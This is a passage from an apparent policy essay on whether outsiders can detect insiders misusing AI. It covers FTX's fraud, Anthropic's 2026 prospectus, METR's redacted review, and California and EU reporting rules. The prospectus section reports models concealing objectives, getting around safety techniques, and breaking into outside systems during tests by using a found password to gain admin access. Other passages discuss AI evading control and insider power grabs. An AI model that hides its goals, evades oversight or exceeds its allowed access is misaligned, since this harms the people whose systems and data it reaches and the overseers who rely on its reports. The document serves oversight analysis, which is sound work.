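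FTX's special treatment of Alameda was written into its software. The SEC alleges that in August 2019, long before the large fundraising rounds, Bankman-Fried ordered code that eventually let Alameda's account on the exchange fall below zero without any collateral, which no other customer's account could do. From May 2020, Alameda was also exempt from the automatic sale of a customer's holdings when collateral ran short, and its credit limit grew to tens of billions of dollars. Customers sent further billions directly to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some of them in the name of a subsidiary whose website did not mention Alameda. Nishad Singh, FTX's co-lead engineer, wrote code that made the diversion possible, according to the SEC (2023). Someone who could read the code and search the customer database might have found the exemption, which a spreadsheet of revenue and daily users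 could not show.

Temasek owned less than 1% of FTX. An investor with a stake that small pays the whole cost of a deeper check but gets little of the benefit, and may lose the deal by asking for too much. This is consistent with the fraud data, in which shareholders exposed only 3.3% of cases. Investors competing for shares in an AI company, as they have for Anthropic's, have no stronger incentive to insist on deeper checks.

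### A leaked balance sheet

Bankman-Fried also tried to build a good reputation in Washington. The SEC's complaint describes a public relations campaign that presented him as a champion of regulation, and alleges that he spent customers' money on large political donations. Other people in the industry resented his proposals for regulating it. White quotes one developer who accused him, shortly before the collapse, of trying to kill decentralised finance. It is unclear whether the donations won FTX any leniency. The exchange was also hard for American regulators to reach, because it was an Antiguan company operating from Hong Kong and the Bahamas and was not allowed to serve customers in the United States. The SEC sued Bankman-Fried on 13 December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy.

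By then a reporter's article had already damaged FTX. On 2 November, CoinDesk's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur* described a private Alameda balance sheet from the end of June. The balance sheet listed $14.6 billion in assets, including $5.8 billion in FTT, a token that FTX had created. All the FTT in circulation was worth $5.1 billion, according to FTX's website, so Alameda could never have sold its holdings for anything near their stated value. The article did not accuse anyone of fraud or mention customers' deposits, and it noted that there was nothing wrong in itself with holding the token.

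CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Empire Was Crushed by This Infamous Balance Sheet* (2023) describes what followed the original article. Four days later, Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its large holding of FTT. The price fell and customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. Two days after the announcement, Bankman-Fried asked Binance for a rescue, which fell through within a day, and on 11 November his companies filed for bankruptcy.

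The fraud had lasted about three and a half years, nearly three times the median in the earlier study, and it ended nine days after the leak. CoinDesk has kept its sources secret, so the public does not know whether the document came from an employee, a lender or somebody else. The fraud might eventually have collapsed without the leak, because crypto prices had crashed in May 2022 and Alameda had been repaying its lenders with more of FTX customers' money. But none of the routine checks had stopped the fraud, and its exposure depended on one person's decision to pass on a document.

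A competitor and FTX's customers responded, and they were able to bring the company down because it owed the customers money they could demand at any time. Neither needed a government's permission to act, so political favour could not have protected FTX from them.

### From false accounts to misused models

False accounts contradict other records, such as a bank statement or a customer's deposit, so new auditors could find old frauds at Andersen's former clients. An executive who uses an unreleased model to plan a hacking campaign need not falsify anything. The evidence would be in the company's own usage logs, which outsiders cannot check against other records. Dyck and colleagues doubted that even highly motivated auditors would notice price-fixing, and misuse of a model is even further from what auditors examine. Ordinary corporate scrutiny would therefore probably catch less than one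 third of such misuse.

FTX is a closer parallel to insider misuse of an AI model than most accounting frauds are, because a few people hid the misconduct in software that outsiders never saw. But the misconduct left a shortfall in the accounts, which eventually exposed it. Insiders who misuse a model may leave no such shortfall. Customers could not stop them by leaving, either, because mass cancellations would hurt revenue but the insiders would still have the models and chips, perhaps for long enough to finish.

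An attempt to seize power, however, would cause far more alarm than inflated earnings. An accountant who keeps quiet about a dubious revenue figure might well speak up about a coup, which would also interest police and intelligence services that ignore bookkeeping. The fraud data offer some support for this. The press exposed 13% of all the cases, but 24% when Dyck and colleagues weighted them by penalties and settlements. Inside information also gave whistleblowers no clear advantage in the weighted results, which suggests that outsiders will make the effort to investigate when the stakes are high. However, heavy press coverage can itself increase a settlement, which may explain part of the press's larger share in the weighted results.

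Fear of exposure presumably keeps many executives honest, although neither study shows how many. Even so, about one large company in ten was committing securities fraud. The penalty for a failed coup would be much harsher than for fraud, which should deter more people. But successful coup plotters, unlike successful fraudsters, would control the courts that might have punished them.

People also can't be alarmed until somebody recognises the plan behind what looks like ordinary business. Higher stakes should therefore raise r, the chance that an exposure brings a response, more than they raise λ. The fraud record suggests a λ of 0.15. At that value, even if every exposure were certain to bring a response, the insiders' chance in the worked example would fall only from 0.28 to 0.26. Alarm would make a large difference only if it also led people to look much harder before they had evidence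 of a plot, as the auditors did after Enron.

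## What a stock market listing makes a company disclose: Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

FTX could raise money based on a spreadsheet because it sold its shares privately. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the SEC. Anthropic filed one in 2026 for an $81 billion offering. Outsiders learned from it how much money and computing power the company's insiders control, but little about how they use them.

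### What goes into a prospectus

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company registers its shares on Form S-1, most of which is the prospectus. The company must publish audited accounts, usually for three years, explain its results, describe the risks of buying the shares, and identify its large shareholders and anyone who controls it. It must also report deals worth more than $120,000 with its directors, executives, large shareholders and their close relatives. FTX's dealings with Alameda would have fallen under that rule, although an executive who deceives investors in private might well lie in a prospectus too.

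Much of this applies only to material facts. The US Supreme Court held in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the court added in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that materiality depends on both their probability and their size. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Hot demand lifts Anthropic IPO price to US$83 a share* (2026). Even a 1% chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of about $15 billion, which a reasonable investor would want to know about.

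Catastrophes can therefore be material, but only through the losses they cause shareholders. Harm to other people counts if it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti traces prospectuses to the railway manias and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

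Companies take these documents seriously because they can be sued over them. If a prospectus contains a material misstatement or leaves out a required fact, buyers can claim damages from the company even for an honest mistake. Directors, the executives who sign it and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care. Damages cannot exceed the price the public paid. Deliberately making a false statement is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

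The SEC's staff read the filing and send the company questions, but they don't inspect data centres or test models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for the filing's accuracy. The SEC can delay a share sale if the disclosure is inadequate, but it cannot refuse one because the company's product is dangerous.

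### Five months in private

The SEC lets a company submit its first draft confidentially if it publishes the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft. MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) noted that the description of the risks would stay confidential for the time being. The SEC's staff could read the document for 147 days before the public could, although PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gave a few revenue figures from the filing on 29 September.

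Anthropic published the full prospectus on 26 October. Its accounts stopped at the end of June, and some people accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and that was too little time to prepare accounts to the standard of a prospectus. Anthropic included the results in its first amendment, on 2 November. They were worse than the second quarter's, mostly because the company had spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

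These are the main figures from the two filings. The 2025 revenue, cash and liabilities come from a Chinese report, Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), and the rest from Rijo:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $974 million |
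| Operating loss, third quarter | $567 million |
| Cash | $131.7 billion |
| Total liabilities | $117.5 billion |
| Purchases and leases already agreed, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion |
| Commitment to Google's cloud service | $121.3 billion |

The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of it was an accounting effect. Anthropic had become more valuable, so it had to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares.

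The cash alone is about 130 times what Aum Shinrikyo owned. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly seven times that amount on computing over about two decades. The October filing had left the total for computing blank, and readers who added up the parts got different answers. Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, got $750 billion.

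Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share with no claim on profits. A trust run by people with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board.

### How to word a catastrophe

Six weeks before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Anthropic wrote in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026) quotes another passage, which mentions risks "to society" and adds the condition "if not developed and deployed responsibly".

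Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out several more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and the company may become less able to measure their alignment. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

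Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic's risk section reports that four of the company's models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

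The State of AI, a newsletter, gives another reason to take the warnings seriously: in a prospectus they are statements to investors, and Anthropic is liable for them. Before that, talking about existential risk had few downsides for the company and set it apart from its rivals as the safety-conscious one.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats aligning AI as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks Anthropic also plays down how much it would give up for safety, because it wants investors to see it as both a normal company and one with a great mission.

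The length of the risk section is poor evidence of frankness, because companies list every risk their lawyers can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic would also have found it hard to omit the risk that AI destroys humanity, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The phrase "could pose" fits that estimate but would also fit a probability of one in a million, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint. The disclosures about the break-ins are better evidence for Mills, because they are specific and embarrassing and describe events that had already happened.

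Anthropic also touches on the danger that insiders pose, warning in the filing that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". But Nolan describes misuse by hackers, people who might cause biological harm, and authoritarian governments, and none by an AI company's own executives.

### A threshold crossed between drafts

The most important new information came in the amendments. Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches that threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles.

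*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for such a doubling. Automated research, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company can either observe the doubling or expect it.

Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2,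 its newest released model, and judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

The statement bears on insiders because faster progress would leave outsiders less time to catch them.

Securities law probably helped prompt the statement. The 1995 law that shields companies' forecasts from many lawsuits does not cover an initial public offering. Courts have also objected when companies describe a known problem as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for allegedly doing this with a security flaw. An executive who expected to meet the threshold and kept quiet would have been taking a legal risk.

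Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so without the offering the public might have had to wait for this information. The wait might have been short, since Anthropic had said it planned to publish more on the acceleration soon.

The statement also leaves out which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected and when. The forecasts remain confidential. METR, an outside evaluator with access to more of the evidence, had already found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration.

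### Half a trillion dollars of orders

The 10 November amendment also gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and banks began to collect orders. Two days later, investors had asked for about six times as many shares as were available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). By 18 November, orders had reached roughly $500 billion, about $100 billion of it from ordinary savers. Anthropic increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and set the price at $83, above the top of its range. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had cleared the registration that day and that trading would begin on 19 November.

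The order total overstates demand. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, warns that such orders are nonbinding and padded. Investors who expect to receive a fraction of what they request have a reason to request more. Still, the warnings about humanity and the new statement about the threshold clearly did not deter buyers.

Some may have read the threshold as good news. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning its AI improves the next generation of AI, and Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. For a shareholder, then, the statement of 10 November was partly a report that the plan was working. Amodei himself emphasised commercial concerns that week. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*, quotes his remark that "compute is the deepest business dilemma".

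Investors may still have thought a catastrophe possible. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, so the share price barely reflects harm to other people. Someone who expects AI to be either very profitable or disastrous for everyone may want to own the shares, because owning them does not make the disaster worse for that person.

Investors who objected could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders. The founders sold about 24 million shares, worth nearly $2 billion at the final price, without putting their majority at risk. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares. These companies know enough about AI to ask good questions, but several also sell Anthropic its computing power and have an interest in its growth.

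### What stays inside the company

Securities rules do not specifically require a prospectus to describe what a company's unreleased models can do, who may use them or for what purpose. The requirement to disclose material facts could cover some of this information, but a company can usually meet it with a general warning, as Anthropic did when it referred to "future models" without naming any.

The accounts would not show whether a model had been misused either. According to Huxiu, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, which comes to about $7.8 billion. If an executive had diverted 1% of that to a private project, it would have received $78 million worth of computing in six months, and readers of the accounts would have seen only the total.

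A project like that might well be legally material. Under SEC staff guidance from 1999, even a small misstatement can be material if it hides an unlawful transaction. But somebody has to know about the project before the company can disclose it, and the executives who ordered it could also sign the filing.

Anthropic warns in the filing that, as Claude does more of its work, the company may lose visibility into processes that people then struggle to understand and control. Fewer employees might then notice an executive's private project. Zinner describes the company's planned remedy, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Outsiders would learn about those records only from the company's reports and from reviewers it chose to give access.

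The prospectus makes some lies riskier for executives. Once they have described their safety rules to investors, an employee who knows the description is false can report it to the SEC. If the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the employee can receive 10% to 30% of the money. Staff therefore have at least one financial incentive to report misuse that has cost the government nothing.

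### After the listing, and OpenAI's delay

After listing, a company must publish audited accounts every year and shorter reports in between, traditionally every quarter. Its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify them. The company must also report certain events within four business days, such as a major contract or the departure of a director. The SEC added serious cyberattacks to that list in 2023, but an executive's use of a model with the company's permission would not clearly count as one. Directors and executives must also disclose their own trades in the company's shares.

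American law imposes no general duty on companies to publish important news at once. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence breaks the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something the company has said misleading. While Anthropic was selling its shares, it revised its statement about the threshold twice in 15 days. Its next full account, the annual report for 2026, is due at the end of March 2027, more than four months after the sale. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right about the speed of AI progress, a lot could happen in those months.

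Listing also attracts short sellers, who have a good record of exposing fraud. But shareholders may push the company to move faster. Mills points out that Anthropic admits in the filing that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and expects pressure from the stock market to make that conflict worse.

OpenAI has so far avoided both the duties and the pressure of a listing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed initial paperwork by early June, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026). In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios expected investors to have OpenAI's prospectus by the time Anthropic set its price. But in September Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. He gave safety and alignment work as the reason and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, according to *Sam Altman rules out an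 OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026).

On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported that OpenAI had delayed its listing to the first half of 2027. OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected.

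Fraud law also covers private share sales, and Sam Bankman-Fried was convicted of conspiring to defraud investors in FTX, a private company. But OpenAI does not have to publish audited accounts, a list of its risks or its executives' dealings with the company. Altman may be sincere about safety, and a company without quarterly expectations to meet may find it easier to delay a dangerous model. Still, until OpenAI lists its shares, the public lacks even the limited information that Anthropic had to provide, and OpenAI decides when to provide it.

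## Who gets to see unreleased models: METR's review of Anthropic and Parliament's request

Anthropic's prospectus revealed little about its unreleased models, but in the months before the share sale the company let a few outsiders study detailed data on them. They worked for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, and wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). They published their conclusions on 5 November, a week after the work ended, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the report, and in December it declined to show that evidence to a committee of the British Parliament.

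### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR used about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace.

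METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also learned when models had become available to most employees. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers these dates especially useful because a model can be helping to build its successor before outsiders know the model exists. In August, Anthropic had also disclosed a "Model 2" that it did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

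METR's access had limits. Its staff did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Auditing the use of computing power is one of the likelier ways to find an executive's private project, since the project would need some, but a split into two broad categories would probably have been too coarse to reveal it. METR was studying the pace of research, and benchmark scores and interviews about that would be unlikely to reveal misuse by executives.

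METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models. METR spent them mostly on data analysis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. No American law requires Anthropic to give METR access, whereas a listed company must have a financial auditor.

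### Twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. These tasks have clear goals and answers that a grader can mark. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

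| Models and method | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa notes that most of these fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

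Judging only by released models, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the Mythos model family, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. Outsiders can check some of METR's work because the graph includes scores for unreleased models.

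METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these.

The doubling may understate how much the internal models help the people who have them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour the doubling would require. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the company's methods use that power. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for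 two to three times. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times the labour.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Nobody outside the company gets that help until Anthropic releases the model. Faster progress also makes any delay a bigger disadvantage. If the pace doubles, a rogue group whose downloaded model is four months behind is missing as much progress as used to take eight months.

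### Two versions of the August risk report

METR published a second document on 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic issued that report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

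The difference matters because a doubling triggers the threshold in Anthropic's safety rules. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, which was below two, but readers could not tell how close to two it was until METR told them nearly twelve weeks later. METR's review may have contributed to Anthropic's statement five days after that that it had met the threshold, although the company had already warned investors that it might.

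METR had found fault with one of these reports before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the claim, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to revise the public report. So evaluators who can read the private papers do catch selective wording and plain mistakes, and the company may correct them, at least when doing so does it little harm.

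### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment of the acceleration. METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

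METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing from the published argument. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on this project and has not seen the full text, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

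METR had worse terms for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because Anthropic could veto the whole review, though it removed nothing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. The heavy redactions in November were probably due to the subject, since rivals would gain more from learning how a company speeds up its research than from most facts about its safeguards.

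In practice, METR could share its main conclusions freely. If evaluators working under the same terms found misconduct, however, executives could redact the details as confidential. METR could report that a finding rested on redacted evidence, which would give readers some warning, but they would have trouble telling whether the redactions hid misconduct or a trade secret.

Some objections to relying on evaluators apply even if executives are honest. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks safety standards cannot develop out of opaque judgements. Financial auditors at least apply published rules, so other accountants can dispute their work.

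### Parliament asks for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for the full report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

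There is a real case for refusing. If Anthropic has found ways to do research faster, publishing them would help its rivals do the same, which people alarmed by METR's findings should not want. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, also defended the redactions by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. A Commons committee can take evidence in private, but it can also decide to publish what it receives, and parliamentary privilege means nobody can sue it for doing so.

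Anthropic had also agreed to METR's review voluntarily. If every such review led to a demand for the raw data, other companies would have a reason to avoid them. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if they were necessary to get the report.

These reasons are weaker grounds for refusing to let people read the report confidentially. White's letter did not offer to show it privately to a few members of the committee, or to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models. Anthropic, rather than someone independent, also decides which details are too dangerous to share, and it has commercial as well as safety reasons to keep them secret.

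### How far a Commons committee can reach

Select committees of the House of Commons can send for "persons, papers and records", and anyone who defies a formal order may be in contempt of Parliament. But the Commons last fined somebody in 1666 and last locked somebody up in 1880. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The House admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

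A committee has even less power over a foreign company. Anthropic's headquarters are in California, where an order from the Commons has no force. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, turned down repeated invitations from a Commons committee in 2018 and faced no legal penalty.

The same committee had more success with Ted Kramer, whose app company was suing Facebook. He had access to internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed. In November 2018, while he was staying in London, the committee sent Parliament's serjeant at arms to his hotel with an order to hand them over. It published about 250 pages the next month. The episode shows that a committee can get a foreign company's secrets if someone brings them into Britain. It also gives Anthropic some reason to worry about what a committee would do with its papers.

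Byrne's committee could summon White or other staff in Anthropic's London office, but those staff may not have the full report. The committee can also question ministers, recommend new laws and criticise the company in public. The US Congress could issue a subpoena, which Anthropic would find much harder to refuse. Mowshowitz recommends that Congress do so, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper.

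### What developers must report by law

Under the reporting duties that California and the European Union have introduced since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025, most of the information goes to officials and not to the public:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers that put a model on the EU market; extra duties normally start at 10^25 training operations |
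| What they report about models before release | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Notice within two weeks that a model has reached the 10^25 threshold or will do so; by the time of release, a report on its risks and how the company has used it |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office of the European Commission |
| What the public sees | The company's general safety framework, with redactions | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risks |
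| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. At the pace METR estimates, about as much progress now happens in three months as used to happen in six. California exempts the summaries from its public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about serious incidents. A company that redacts its published framework must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later find out what it had removed. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

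SB 53 covers misuse by executives poorly. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An executive who directs a model to break into a ministry's computers is overseeing it, so a company could argue that its summary doesn't have to cover that danger.

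The European rules have a different gap, because they apply mainly to models on the market and largely exempt research before release. They may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research and never sells, as Anthropic planned for Model 2. When a company does release a model, it may not disclose how it has used the model until the release, after months of internal use.

The Commission has stronger powers than California to act on what it learns. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

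Both sets of rules leave gaps in outside checks. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require it to give them any particular access. The European code asks for independent evaluators, with exceptions. Officials in Sacramento and Brussels will therefore often read accounts by the company's own staff, who cannot report a project that executives have hidden from them.

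## Employees, reporters and courts: how OpenAI's internal papers became public

An employee who finds a hidden project can tell outsiders. In the fraud studies, employees exposed about one in six of the cases that management did not reveal itself. Former OpenAI staff exposed a smaller matter by giving a reporter secret exit agreements. The reporter published them in May 2024, and OpenAI changed its conduct within a week. Other internal papers became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Some were seven years old by then, and Musk lost the case.

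### An agreement that staff could not mention

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed broke it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. These shares could be worth millions of dollars and often made up most of an employee's pay.

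The threat had been in OpenAI's paperwork since 2019. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, acknowledged this in a message to staff that someone leaked to Vox, which published Piper's reports. The threat stayed out of the news for about five years, even though the people who received it were leaving and had no career at OpenAI to protect. Money explains much of their silence. When some asked for time to find a lawyer, OpenAI gave them a seven-day deadline and reminded them that refusing to sign could affect their shares. Others may not have understood what they were signing. One former employee, commenting on the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, recalled assuming that the clause couldn't possibly forbid true and reasonable criticism.

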